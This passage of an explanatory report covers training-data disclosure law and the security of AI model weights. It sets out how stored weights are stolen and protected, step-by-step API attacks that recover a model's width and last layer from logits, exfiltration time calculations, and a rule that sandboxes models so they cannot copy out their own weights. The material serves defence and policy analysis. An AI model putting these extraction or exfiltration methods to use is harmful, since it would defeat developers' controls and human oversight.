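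The First Amendment claim came closer to succeeding. A law that compels speech must usually pass strict scrutiny, which means it must serve a compelling purpose and be tightly fitted to it. The judge thought the disclosures were probably commercial speech, because they help people choose between products, so he applied a less demanding test. He saw a "distinct possibility" that xAI would win this claim, but an injunction requires a likelihood of success. He also noted that the evidence did not yet settle whether California demands more disclosure than it needs.

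xAI appealed, and the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, heard the case on 18 November 2026. Judge Danielle Forrest asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information would end, according to Popular AI. The court had published no decision by 28 November, and the duty to disclose remains in force. The appeal concerns only the injunction, so even a win for xAI would not settle whether the law is constitutional.

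Maynard found that xAI has completed the EU's template for Grok 4.5. This makes it harder for xAI to argue that any public summary would destroy its secrets. That doesn't defeat the claim against California, though, because AB 2013 requires some disclosures that the template doesn't, and its list of 12 topics is open-ended.

### Trade secrets and security against disclosure

The trade-secret objection is strongest for how developers choose and mix data. They spend a lot of money finding out which sources improve a model, and a detailed list could save a competitor some of that cost. xAI argues that even a partial account of its sources could show rivals what to collect. The objection is much weaker for documentation that only regulators see, because the AI Act requires them to keep it confidential.

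Publishing a domain list may also help an attacker. Carlini and colleagues showed that an attacker can cheaply buy expired domains that datasets still list. A list of 200,000 domains would show which ones matter most to a particular developer, although the most popular sites are easy to guess without it. An attacker could not use the list to poison the model it describes, since the developer has already collected the data, but the next model will probably draw on many of the same sites. A developer could reduce this risk by checking before each new crawl whether any domains have changed hands.

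Supporters of disclosure mostly defend less detailed requirements. Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology's *Brief of Amici Curiae* (2026) compares AB 2013 to a food label and stresses that the law does not require developers to hand over datasets or source code. The Knight First Amendment Institute argues that the companies building AI systems should not decide what the public knows about them.

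There is also a safety argument for disclosure. CAIDP's *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)* suggests that removing certain material from the training data is probably the best safeguard against models that help people make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, and that outsiders can't tell whether a developer has removed it. The summaries published so far would not let them check. The phrase "filtered for safety" could describe a thorough removal of dangerous virology papers or a filter based on a short list of banned words. A list of the removed papers would let outsiders check, but it would also show attackers which papers to read, so developers should give it to a regulator rather than publish it.

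The arguments for public summaries therefore depend on details that developers have mostly left out. An illustrator who wants to know whether Grok was trained on a particular drawing gets, at best, a source and a collection period to investigate. The hash trees described earlier offer a compromise, since a developer could publish only the root and let a court or regulator handle questions about particular drawings.

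### How often dataset records are wrong

Even an honest developer may publish false information, because the records that come with public datasets are often incomplete or wrong. The Data Provenance Initiative, a group of AI researchers and lawyers, audited more than 1,800 text datasets in 2023. It found that popular hosting sites stated no licence for more than 70% of the datasets, and that the licence information had error rates above 50%. Many labels were more permissive than the licence the dataset's creator had chosen.

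A later audit by the same group, published in December 2024, covered almost 4,000 text, speech and video datasets. Fewer than a third had restrictive licences of their own, but more than 80% of the underlying content came from sources that restricted commercial use. Compiling the content into datasets had hidden these restrictions, so a developer who records only a dataset's licence will miss them. The record should also include the terms of the original sources.

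Those terms can change quickly. In another 2024 study, the initiative examined 14,000 web domains behind common training datasets. Within about a year, site owners had barred AI crawlers from more than 5% of the text in C4, a widely used 2019 web crawl, and from more than 28% of the text from C4's most important and actively maintained sources. A developer that says it respected opt-outs therefore needs to record when it checked them.

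A developer's own records can also be inadequate. In a copyright case, Meta identified only nine magazine issues, from a 17-year period, that it had used for training. The judge said the idea that Meta had used only those nine "seems rather fanciful to me", according to Law360's *Meta's 'Fanciful' AI Training Disclosures Leave Judge Doubtful*. The judge's doubt doesn't prove the list was incomplete, but a searchable record with a hash for every file would have made the question much easier to settle.

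### Synthetic data, user conversations and bought transcripts

Synthetic data has no web address, so its source is the model that generated it. OpenAI reports that it generated data for GPT-6 Astra using GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6, along with specialised internal and third-party models that it does not name. AB 2013 requires developers to disclose whether they used synthetic data, but not which model produced it.

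Recording exactly which model generated training data matters for security. Draganov and colleagues showed that a model can pass on a bias through text that looks harmless, so a developer who discovers a backdoor in a model needs to find all the data it generated. A useful record would include the model's version, the hash of its weights, the prompts, the date and any filters.

User conversations raise a different problem, because keeping good records can conflict with privacy. In the EU template, providers state whether they trained the model on users' interactions with it, and then whether they used interactions with their other products. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI answered no to the first and yes to the second, naming ChatGPT and Codex. The second answer is more informative, because a newly released model has had few users, if any.

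To honour opt-outs and deletion requests, the developer has to know which conversations came from which account. But a permanent file linking people to their conversations is a serious privacy risk, and data protection law generally requires companies to delete personal data they no longer need. If the developer deletes the text and keeps only its hash, anyone can still hash likely short messages and look for matches in the log. Adding a secret random value to each message before hashing prevents this, and the developer can destroy that value when it no longer needs the record.

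Purchased transcripts, such as the Claude conversations that some labs have bought, raise both these problems because they are partly synthetic and partly written by users who may not know that anyone sold them. The EU template's section on synthetic data covers data that the provider created or had others create on its behalf, which would not obviously include conversations that already existed when the provider bought them. The provider could instead report them as a private third-party dataset, with a general description that doesn't mention Claude.

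AB 2013 requires developers to disclose the sources or owners of their datasets and whether they bought them, but an answer such as "licensed from data vendors" might not reveal who those sources or owners are. Inflection AI's *Training Data Transparency Statement* (2025) mentions datasets generated using "synthetic distilled data", which suggests that another model's outputs were involved, possibly with permission.

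China's requirement of a contract and assurances from the supplier comes closest to getting buyers the information they need. A buyer of transcripts should ask which model produced them, through whose accounts, on what dates, and with whose permission. A supplier who obtained them improperly may lie, but the buyer can check written answers. A buyer who never asked will also find it harder to claim good faith.

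## Protecting stored model weights from theft

If somebody steals a model's weights, the copied file keeps working, and nobody can recall it from computers the developer doesn't control. By contrast, the developer can cancel a leaked API key, and if it discovers poisoned training data, it can retrain the model or go back to an earlier copy.

The thief also avoids nearly all the cost of making the model. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) cites a reported training cost of $78 million for GPT-4 and an estimated cost of less than half a cent to generate 1,000 tokens. At that price, $78 million would pay for more than 15 trillion tokens of output. The thief needs to know the model's architecture (how its layers fit together), but may be able to infer it from the weights. The stolen copy runs without the developer's filters or account checks, and further training can remove its refusals.

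The weights of at least one leading model have already leaked. In early 2023 Meta gave the LLaMA weights to approved researchers, and within about a week somebody had posted them online for anyone to download. A stolen model loses commercial value as newer ones overtake it, but it keeps any dangerous abilities it has.

### RAND's five security levels

RAND interviewed 32 experts and listed 38 ways to steal weights, from exploiting unpatched software to bribery and armed break-ins. It then defined five security levels (SL1 to SL5) by the attackers each should stop:

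| Level | Attackers it should stop | Examples of what it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and experienced hackers who attack at random | Multi-factor login, access logs |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate or untargeted effort | Weights kept only on servers, external security reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies and insiders | Restricted interfaces to the weights, an insider threat programme |
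| SL4 | Leading state-backed groups, in most of their standard operations | Hardware limits on outgoing data, confidential computing |
| SL5 | The most capable states, in most of their top-priority operations | Storage on a completely isolated network |

Each level includes the measures of the levels below it. RAND also asks for two independent layers of security at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5. States may know of many zero-days, which are flaws that the software's makers have not discovered, so a developer has to assume that some of its layers will fail.

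SL4 and SL5 differ mainly in how much effort a state puts into one target. SL4 should stop operations that the top cyber powers can run more than 100 times a year, while SL5 concerns the handful they care about most. In 2024 RAND judged SL5 impossible to achieve at the time and expected developers to need help from national security agencies to reach it. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, whose first version appeared in 2026, begins to turn SL5 into requirements for data centres.

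### Where leading developers stand

On 4 December 2026, the Financial Times reported that security reviews had placed OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3. According to Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*, the newspaper attributed the ratings to two people familiar with the matter. Anthropic objected that RAND had made the assessments without access to its internal systems.

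Faisal reports that Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, calls sophisticated insiders and state attackers using new chains of zero-days "out of scope" for its current safeguards. The company acknowledged that its security was not good enough for models at least as capable as Claude Opus 4. It added that no other frontier developer met that standard either, and that it was investing heavily to do so.

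Two incidents in 2026 showed that people without a state's resources could get past some developers' defences. CBS News' *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model* (2026) describes how researchers from Hacktron, a small Indian security firm, broke into OpenAI. Breaking into a company's network does not by itself give an intruder the weights, which should be protected by further layers of security.

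A few contractors at data-labelling companies exploited a flaw to get an API key and used Anthropic models outside their assigned work, including the powerful Mythos Preview. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, nobody took any weights, and Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning of it. But the access had been open for several weeks, and Anthropic learned of it from an outside tip, which suggests that its own monitoring had missed it.

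### Fewer copies and fewer people with access

Copies of a model's weights tend to accumulate within a company. Training produces intermediate copies, researchers want their own copies for experiments, and each data centre that serves customers needs one. RAND warns that a single poorly protected copy can defeat otherwise comprehensive security. Developers therefore need to know where every copy is and keep all copies on a small number of monitored systems.

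Under the principle of least privilege, each person and program has only the access their work requires. An engineer who maintains the billing page needs no access to the weights. A researcher who tests or fine-tunes the model needs to use the weights but rarely needs to read the files. At SL3, authorised staff work through a software interface designed to make copying the weights difficult, and the most sensitive actions need approval from more than one person.

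RAND's experts disagreed about how many people should have access to the weights. Some insisted that weights could not be secure unless the number fell to perhaps a few dozen, while others thought such a cut unnecessary or unworkable. Restricted interfaces reduce this conflict between security and access by letting many people work with a model that few of them could copy.

Insiders are hard to stop because they have legitimate access and may know which actions set off an alarm. SL2 does not cover them. Background checks help with hiring, but they can't identify an employee who is bribed or blackmailed two years later. Requiring a second person's approval forces the attacker to corrupt two people or to steal two identities, as the LiteLLM attacker did in October. Tying each approval to a physical device makes stealing identities harder.

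### Encryption in storage and in use

Encrypted weights are useless to a thief who doesn't have the key, so developers keep the key in a separate system. However, a server has to decrypt the weights to run the model, and an intruder who controls the server at that point can read them from its memory.

Confidential computing is meant to stop a server's administrators from copying decrypted model weights. The processor reserves an area of memory that even the operating system and administrators can't read. It then signs a statement, called an attestation, that includes a hash of the program running there. The system that holds the decryption key releases it only if this hash matches that of the approved program. The processor then decrypts the weights inside the protected area. If an administrator substitutes a program that copies the weights to a disk, the hash won't match and the program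 won't receive the key.

Confidential computing does not help if the approved program has a flaw that leaks the weights. An attacker may also be able to infer secrets from side channels, such as the hardware's power use or timing. RAND's experts overwhelmingly agreed that it was the right next step, although in mid-2024 the technology was not ready for production use.

### Limiting outgoing data

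Weights take up far more space than the text a model sends to its customers. Developers can exploit this by capping how much data may leave the systems that hold the weights. The minimum time needed to move a model out is

time = size of the model ÷ permitted rate.

A one-terabyte model contains 8 × 10^12 bits. If transfers are capped at one megabit (10^6 bits) per second, a thief would need 8 × 10^6 seconds, or about 93 days, to copy it. Thieves can shorten this by rounding each weight from 16 bits to 4, which makes the files a quarter of the size but usually reduces the model's quality somewhat.

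| Permitted rate | One terabyte | After compression to 250 gigabytes |
|---|---|---|
| 10 gigabits per second | 13 minutes | 3 minutes |
| 100 megabits per second | 22 hours | 6 hours |
| 1 megabit per second | 93 days | 23 days |

The cap does not make theft impossible, but it gives the developer more time to notice. It has to apply to the combined traffic of all the servers. At about four bytes per token, one megabit per second carries some 31,000 tokens of text per second, and a popular service needs many times that. If a developer ran 1,000 servers and capped each at one megabit per second, a thief who controlled all of them could send a different thousandth of the model from each and finish in two hours and 13 minutes.

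RAND's experts argued heatedly about limiting how much data can leave the systems that hold the weights. Some thought such limits extremely useful and cheap, while others thought them ineffective and harmful to legitimate use. Their value probably depends on how much data the service normally sends and how well the developer can tell responses to customers from stolen weights. RAND's Security Level 4 (SL4) requires the limit to be built into hardware, since an intruder with administrator access could switch off a software limit. Anthropic announced its first bandwidth limits in May 2025, along with a rule that two people must authorise access to weights.

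Network limits do not stop someone from walking out with a drive, so data centres also need guards, searches and restrictions on personal devices. Network limits also do not protect the research know-how behind the model. A brief conversation or a glimpse of a screen can be enough to give away some methods, according to RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026). Such know-how also accumulates in staff messages. According to *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a hacker reportedly got into OpenAI's internal messaging system in 2023.

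### The EU Code's security measures

The EU Code of Practice gives the most detailed list of security measures that regulators use for foundation models. In Commitment 6 of its *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025), signatories commit to adequate cybersecurity for their models and physical infrastructure throughout each model's life, so that the risks from unauthorised release, unauthorised access and theft remain acceptable.

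Signatories first set a "Security Goal", which names the attackers they intend to stop. It must include insiders and outside attackers who do not work for a state, which roughly corresponds to SL3. It must also include "other expected threat actors", but the company itself judges whether to expect a state. Signatories then adopt measures to meet the goal:

| Area | Main measures |
|---|---|
| Copies | Keep a register of every device and location that stores the weights, with alerts if someone copies them to an unmanaged device |
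| Encryption | Encrypt weights in storage and transit, decrypt them only into temporary memory, and use confidential computing where appropriate |
| Access | Authorise only the people and software that need it, require multi-factor login, and review permissions at least every six months |
| Interfaces | Review the code that can reach the weights, and reduce the risk of theft through methods such as limits on output |
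| Premises | Restrict entry to data centres and inspect them for unauthorised people and devices |
| Insiders | Check the backgrounds of staff and contractors who could get access, and run models in sandboxes so that they can't copy out their own weights |
| Testing | Use outside security reviews, simulated attacks and intrusion detection |

A signatory can replace a measure with another that achieves the same objective. This partly addresses an industry request, made in a submission during the drafting period, for risk-based goals instead of prescriptive rules on protecting stored weights.

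The commitment does not apply to models without systemic risk, or to any model less capable than one whose weights are already public, since a thief would have little reason to steal it. The commitment ends once the developer publishes the weights or securely deletes them. Companies that have not signed the chapter are exempt from this list but must still provide adequate cybersecurity under Article 55 of the AI Act.

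### California's disclosure rule

According to Mayer Brown's (2025) summary, SB 53 requires a large frontier developer to publish its approach to cybersecurity practices that "secure unreleased model weights from unauthorized modification or transfer" by insiders or outsiders. It does not require particular security measures. The rule covers models that customers can use only through an API as well as those awaiting launch, because the weights of both are unreleased.

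The provision applies only to large frontier developers and sets no minimum level of security. Because California can penalise these developers for breaking their own frameworks, a cautious lawyer might advise them to promise as little as possible.

Developers may also redact what they publish in order to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, as the law firm ZwillGen notes. Some secrecy is sensible, because a precise description of the defences would help an attacker plan. But redaction may also leave readers of the published framework unable to tell a strong defence from a weak one.

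### Are the targets high enough?

Brianna Rosen, a former White House security official who has studied the practices of OpenAI and Anthropic, told the Financial Times that the two companies were "not even fully" at SL3. She considers even that level far too low to stop a state such as China. Anne Neuberger, a former US deputy national security adviser, thinks the companies' spending on cybersecurity does not match their warnings about AI. Faisal reports that she thinks the government should require them to do more.

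Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, made a similar case against copying SB 53 at the federal level in *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025). The group preferred the bill that New York's legislature had passed, which required reasonable cybersecurity protections instead of only a description of them. It also wanted federal agencies to have the power to set and enforce security standards.

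Experts do not agree on what a higher standard should contain. Opinions among RAND's experts ranged from believing that the SL3 measures would stop every attacker to believing that no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. The most disputed SL4 and SL5 measures were those that would slow research and collaboration. If only one developer adopted them, it could fall behind its competitors, which is an argument for imposing them on all leading developers at once.

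Outsiders also have trouble checking which level a company has reached. RAND describes its lists of measures as a guide for security teams, not a compliance standard, so two competent reviewers could give the same company different ratings. Anthropic's complaint that the people who assessed it never saw its internal systems is reasonable, but the public cannot see those systems either. A confidential inspection by the AI Office or an independent auditor could test the company's claims without making details of its defences public.

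## Recovering model parameters from API responses

Parameter extraction requires no access to the stored weights, only enough API responses. For the simplest models, it takes only school algebra.

### Solving for a small model

Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, attacked several kinds of small model that companies offered through cloud services. One was logistic regression, which a bank might use to predict whether a borrower will repay. The model multiplies each fact about the borrower by a weight, adds a constant called the bias, and turns the total into a probability. With two facts, *x*₁ and *x*₂, the formula is

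*p* = 1 ÷ (1 + *e*^−(*w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + *b*)).

The attacker chooses *x*₁ and *x*₂, sees *p*, and wants the two weights and the bias. Calculating ln(*p* ÷ (1 − *p*)) undoes the last step and leaves *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + *b*. Each query therefore gives one linear equation, and three queries are enough for three unknowns:

| *x*₁ | *x*₂ | Probability returned | ln(*p* ÷ (1 − *p*)) | What the attacker learns |
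|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 26.89% | −1 | *b* = −1 |
| 1 | 0 | 73.11% | 1 | *w*₁ + *b* = 1, so *w*₁ = 2 |
| 0 | 1 | 18.24% | −1.5 | *w*₂ + *b* = −1.5, so *w*₂ = −0.5 |

The attacker can now predict what the bank's model would return for any borrower, without paying for another query. Copying a model like the bank's with *d* inputs takes *d* + 1 queries, regardless of how much data it was trained on. Tramèr and colleagues needed 41 queries on average, which would have cost less than ten cents at Google's prices. They also copied a model they had trained on Amazon's service, which took 650 queries and 70 seconds. Copying a small neural network with 2,225 parameters took 11,125 queries, and the copy agreed with the original more than 99.9% of the time.

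The obvious defence, returning only "yes" or "no" instead of a probability, did not stop the attack. It forced the attacker to search for inputs where the answer flips, which took up to 100 times as many queries for some models.

This approach does not work on a whole language model, which has billions of unknown weights spread over many non-linear layers. Language models also accept only tokens, so an attacker can't change the input by a tiny amount and measure how the output changes, as earlier attacks on neural networks required. Carlini and colleagues avoid these problems in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* by targeting only the last layer.

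### How outputs reveal a model's width

The last layer's table of weights, **W**, turns a hidden state of *h* numbers into one logit per token. Suppose the attacker has the full list of logits for each of *n* prompts and writes the lists side by side as the columns of a table **Q**. Then

**Q** = **W** · **H**,

where **H** contains the hidden states, with *h* rows and one column per prompt. The rank of a table is the largest number of columns that can be chosen from it so that none of them is a weighted sum of the other chosen ones. The rank of **Q** can't exceed *h*, and with enough varied prompts it almost always equals *h*.

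The toy model below has a vocabulary of four tokens and a hidden state of two numbers. The attacker sees only the logits in the last three columns.

| Token | Row of **W** | Prompt 1, hidden state (1, 2) | Prompt 2, hidden state (3, 1) | Prompt 3, hidden state (2, −1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| B | (0, 1) | 2 | 1 | −1 |
| C | (1, 1) | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| D | (2, −1) | 0 | 5 | 5 |

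Each logit for prompt 3 is the corresponding logit for prompt 2 minus the one for prompt 1. The logits for any further prompt would also be a weighted sum of the logits for the first two prompts, so the attacker concludes that *h* is 2.

Real computers round their results, so the lists never fit together this neatly. The attacker therefore uses singular value decomposition, a standard calculation that finds the independent directions in which the lists vary and measures how much they vary in each. These measurements, called singular values, are 8.95, 3.99 and 0 in the toy model. Rounding would make the last one tiny instead of zero, so the attacker looks for the sharpest drop between values.

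Carlini and colleagues tested this on six open models, and their estimate of the width was within one of the true value for five of them. For GPT-2 Small, they estimated 757 instead of 768 because that model effectively uses only 757 of its dimensions.

The same calculation recovers the last layer in a distorted form, **W** · **G**, where **G** is an unknown *h* × *h* table. In the toy model, the attacker could take the logits for the first two prompts as the stolen layer, giving A = (1, 3), B = (2, 1), C = (3, 4) and D = (0, 5). These are not the true rows, but C is still A + B and D is still 2A − B. The attacker can't identify the true rows from the logits, because an opposite change to the hidden states would cancel the distortion and leave every logit the same.

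### The 2024 attacks on OpenAI's models

OpenAI's API had two features that together let an attacker reconstruct the full list of logits. It returned the logprob (the natural logarithm of the probability) of each of the five most likely tokens, and it let customers add a number, called a logit bias, to a chosen token's logit.

In the earlier example, "Paris" had a logit of 5, "a" had 2 and "Lyon" had 1. If the attacker adds a bias of 10 to "Lyon", the API returns logprobs of −0.0026 for "Lyon" and −6.0026 for "Paris", which puts "Lyon" 6 ahead. The attacker then subtracts the bias of 10 and finds that the logit for "Lyon" is really 4 below the logit for "Paris".

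With five logprobs per response, an attacker can measure the logits of four tokens per query relative to the most likely token. Covering a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens therefore takes 25,000 queries for each prompt. Finding only the model's width, *h*, takes far fewer queries, because the attacker needs logits for slightly more than *h* tokens instead of the whole vocabulary.

Carlini and colleagues got permission from OpenAI to attack five of its models:

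| Model | Width | Cost of finding the width | Cost of recovering the last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | Withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

OpenAI confirmed that all five widths were correct and asked the researchers not to publish the last two. The researchers recovered the last layer only for ada and babbage, and later deleted the data.

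Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024) independently found the same weakness in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*. They collected nearly 6,000 lists of probabilities from a version of gpt-3.5-turbo, at an estimated cost of under $1,000. The singular values dropped between the 4,600th and the 4,650th. They guessed that the model's true width was 4,096, because developers usually choose powers of two and corrupted responses could only have made the estimate too high. Most known models of that width have about seven billion parameters, so they thought gpt-3.5-turbo probably used a similar number for each token. They published this estimate, although it was less certain than the confirmed figures that the first group kept secret.

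The attacks revealed nothing about the layers that produce the hidden state, which contain most of the weights. Carlini and colleagues thought the attacks were unlikely to extend directly to the whole model, because the algebra they rely on fails after a single non-linear step. The researchers also suggested a way to remove the distortion in the stolen layer. Companies often store each weight in four or eight bits, and perhaps only one undistorted version of the layer would fit the few values this permits. Finding that version is computationally hard in general, though some cases may be easier.

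### How developers restricted their APIs

Carlini and colleagues warned the affected companies in December 2023. Google changed its API after the usual 90-day disclosure period, and OpenAI followed on 3 March 2024. Both limited customers' use of logit bias and logprobs together. Anthropic had never offered logit bias, so its models were not vulnerable to this attack.

In *Logit_bias does not work now*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a customer reported that logit bias still affected which token the model picked but no longer changed the logprobs. Previously, a company that sorted complaints into "billing", "delivery" and "other" could add a large bias to those three labels and read off the probability of each. After the change, the API returned the model's ordinary top tokens, which might not include all three labels. According to another thread, *Does logit_bias remove tokens from top_logprobs?*,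 the list had grown from five tokens to 20. The longer list would have helped some customers who had used logit bias this way.

The restriction increased the number of queries the attack needed but did not prevent it. *Language Model Inversion* (2023) had already shown how to recover probabilities using only logit bias and the token the model picks. In the example above, the attacker looks for the smallest bias that makes the model answer "Lyon" instead of "Paris". The attacker first tries 5, which is enough, then 2.5 and 3.75, which are too small, then 4.375 and 4.0625, which are enough. After these five queries, the attacker knows that the gap is between 3.75 and 4.0625, and each further query halves the range.

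Carlini and colleagues improved this search by testing several tokens at once. Their best version needed 3.7 queries per logit, about 15 times as many as the attack with logprobs. Finlayson and colleagues estimated that having to use the simpler search would raise the cost of recovering a distorted last layer of a model like gpt-3.5-turbo from about $500 to $16,000. A company that wanted to know a competitor's architecture could easily afford that.

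Removing logit bias altogether is more effective, but customers also use it to block unwanted words or force the model to follow a format. Carlini and colleagues suggested replacing it with a list of forbidden tokens, which would preserve some of these uses. They also proposed adding random dimensions to the last layer so that the model looks wider than it is. They made GPT-2 Small, which has 768 dimensions, appear to have 1,024.

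Finlayson and colleagues argued against fixing the weakness because customers could use it to check what they were buying. The set of logit lists that a model can produce identifies it like a signature. If a model's logits change but still fit the old signature, the developer has probably changed a hidden instruction or retrained only part of the model. If the signature changes too, the update was probably more thorough. They thought these checks were worth more than keeping a model's width secret, since knowing the width does not help a competitor build a better model. That view is reasonable for width alone, but a developer also has to consider what a future attack might do with the same access.

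### What newer APIs still reveal

*Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access* (Ellis, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that by July 2026 most commercial providers returned at most the logprob of the chosen token and no longer accepted logit bias. OpenAI's rules vary by model. Microsoft, which also sells access to OpenAI's models, listed logprobs and logit bias as unsupported for reasoning models in its 2025 documentation. One customer who moved from GPT-4o to gpt-5-mini complained in *Logprobs deprecated for gpt-5 models?* that they could no longer use logprobs to score the model's confidence in its answers.

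Some later OpenAI models returned logprobs again when customers switched reasoning off. In *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, users who tested GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.4 got the chosen token's logprob from each model. Requests for two or more alternatives caused server errors on several models, but one user later got 20 alternatives from GPT-5.4. The errors may have been bugs rather than a security policy.

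A short list of logprobs can reveal which number format a model uses for its logits. Suppose a format could store only whole numbers, and the API returned logprobs of −0.3, −2.3 and −5.3. Adding 0.3 turns them all into whole numbers, which would be an unlikely coincidence in a finer format. In *Extracting Model Precision from 20 Logprobs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues found from 20 logprobs in a single response that GPT-4 used a 32-bit format and GPT-4o a 16-bit one.

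Logprobs can also leak information about the input. *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions* (2025) describes an attacker who uses them to reconstruct a hidden prompt, such as a company's private instructions to its chatbot. *What do your logits know?* (2026) reports that the top 20 logits revealed details of the input that the question had not asked about. Developers therefore have reason to restrict logprobs even if they don't mind competitors knowing a model's width.

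Ellis and colleagues showed that an attacker can estimate the width from one logprob at a time, without logit bias. The attacker sees a token's logprob only when the model outputs that token, so the attack needs to produce many different tokens. The researchers used prompts of five random characters from scripts such as Arabic, Braille and emoji, which gave little indication of what should come next. They also raised the temperature setting to make unlikely tokens more common. They sampled each of 20,000 prompts up to a million times and kept a set of prompts and tokens for which they had every logprob. In the 2024 attack, the values dropped sharply at the true width, but here they declined gradually, so the researchers estimated the width from the way the curve bent.

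The method was tested on 32 open models with up to 30 billion parameters. The estimated width was wrong by 23% on average, exactly right for four models and within 10% for 12. The attack typically used about 400 billion tokens, which would cost $400,000 at $1 per million. It used 12 to 190 times as many tokens as the 2024 attack. The width can still be estimated despite the restrictions, but a rough estimate now costs far more than the exact answer did in 2024.

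Response times gave a cheaper clue to the number of layers. For long prompts and very short answers, Ellis and colleagues modelled the time as

time ≈ *α* + *β* × *L* × *h* × *n*²,

where *L* is the number of layers, *h* the width and *n* the length of the prompt. They found the constants *α* and *β* by timing open models whose dimensions they knew. If a model has the same width as a 32-layer model, but its response time grows 1.5 times as fast with *n*², the formula suggests 48 layers. The width and number of layers together give an estimate of the total number of parameters.

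The timing attack needed only about ten million tokens. For models with at least three billion parameters, its estimates of depth and size were off by about 53% on average, even when the researchers gave it the correct width. They ran the tests on servers they controlled. On a commercial API, unknown hardware and other customers' traffic would probably make the estimates worse.

### Attackers who see only text

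Some APIs return no logprobs but still accept logit bias. One user tested gpt-5-chat-latest and found this combination (*Temperature in GPT-5 models*). An attacker can use the binary search described above on such an API, but it finds only the differences between logits. Adding 100 to every logit would not change the probabilities, so the original values seemed impossible to recover.

*Logit Leakage through Floating-Point Bias Addition* (Chen and Gong, 2026) recovers logits by exploiting rounding. For example, a computer that keeps only three significant digits can store 9.99 but rounds 10.01 to 10.0. If two tokens have the same unknown logit, the attacker can add the same bias to both, plus an extra 0.01 to one of them. That token ranks higher while the totals are below 10, but once the totals reach 10, rounding removes the extra 0.01 and the tokens tie. If they first tie at a bias of 2.75,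 the logit was 7.25. Real computers round in binary, where the gaps between representable numbers double at each power of two, but the principle is the same.

When the attacker knows the rough range of the logits, this method recovers a pair of them in at most 52 queries. Chen and Gong used it on TinyStories-260K, a toy model with about 260,000 parameters, and recovered its entire last layer of 32,768 weights from about 1.4 million token choices. The recovered layer had the same kind of distortion as in 2024 but included a component that the earlier attacks could not recover.

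The experiments did not include commercial APIs, and a production model has a vocabulary hundreds of times larger, which would make the attack much more expensive. A simple fix is for the server to subtract the largest logit from all the others before adding the customer's bias, which removes the information the attack uses. In 9,216 tests with random biases, this never changed which token the model picked.

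If the API accepts no logit bias either, the attacker can still estimate probabilities by sending the same prompt many times. A token with a probability of 5% should appear about 50 times in 1,000 responses, give or take seven. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) found that up to 16 samples per prompt, over a very large number of prompts, were enough to test statistically whether a model came from a particular training run. Recovering the last layer requires much more precise estimates, including for tokens that might appear once in a million responses.

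Testing a model's general knowledge is a cheaper way to estimate its size. Larger models store more obscure facts, and better reasoning can't make up for a fact that a model never stored. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) tested 201 models from 27 companies on 1,400 factual questions at seven levels of obscurity. The scores of models with known sizes give a scale for estimating the sizes of the others. The 90% range extends about threefold in either direction, so an estimate of 300 billion parameters means roughly 100 billion to 900 billion.

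Models that often refuse to answer look smaller than they are, so Li treats the estimates for heavily safety-tuned models as minimums. A developer could disguise its model's size by making it refuse obscure questions, but paying customers would also get fewer answers.

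## Copying a model's abilities by training on its outputs

A company that wants its own model to write code as well as Claude can train it on Claude's answers to coding tasks. This method, called distillation, does not require knowing how many layers Claude has or exploiting a flaw in the API.

### Training a student on answers

The copier usually starts with a student model it has already pre-trained. It chooses tasks in areas where the student is weak, sends them to the teacher, and saves the answers, along with the reasoning traces if it can get them.

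Next, the copier filters the answers it has collected, because the student model will imitate bad answers as readily as good ones. The copier can compare maths answers with known solutions, run code against tests, and have another model judge essays. It also removes refusals and incomplete answers.

The last step is supervised fine-tuning, which adjusts the student's weights to make the teacher's answers more probable. For a prompt *x* and an answer made of tokens *y*₁, *y*₂ and so on, training reduces the loss

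*L* = −Σ ln *p*(*y*ₜ | *x*, *y*₁ … *y*ₜ₋₁),

where *p* is the probability that the student gives to the teacher's next token after seeing the prompt and the answer so far. Suppose the teacher answered "Paris" followed by a full stop, and the student gave these tokens probabilities of 50% and 80%. The loss is 0.69 + 0.22 = 0.91. If training raises the probabilities to 90% and 95%, the loss falls to about 0.16.

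A developer distilling its own model can use the teacher's probabilities as well as its text. In the earlier example, the teacher gave "Paris" 93.6%, "a" 4.7% and "Lyon" 1.7%, and the developer can train the student to match all three numbers at once. An outsider who sees only text gets one token, usually "Paris".

Reasoning traces partly make up for this. The answer to a maths problem may be a single number, while the trace behind it may contain thousands of tokens, each of which the student can learn to predict. The Chinese technology outlet 新智元 reports in *大规模封号来了！OpenAI开打反蒸馏战* (2026) that OpenAI tested how much traces help by training some copies of a student model on exact traces and others on the summaries and final answers that users see. O’Shei adds in *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation* (2026) that a little reinforcement learning followed the fine-tuning.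 The students trained on exact traces generally did better on cybersecurity benchmarks, but the comparison does not show how close either group came to the teacher.

### Using the stronger model as a grader

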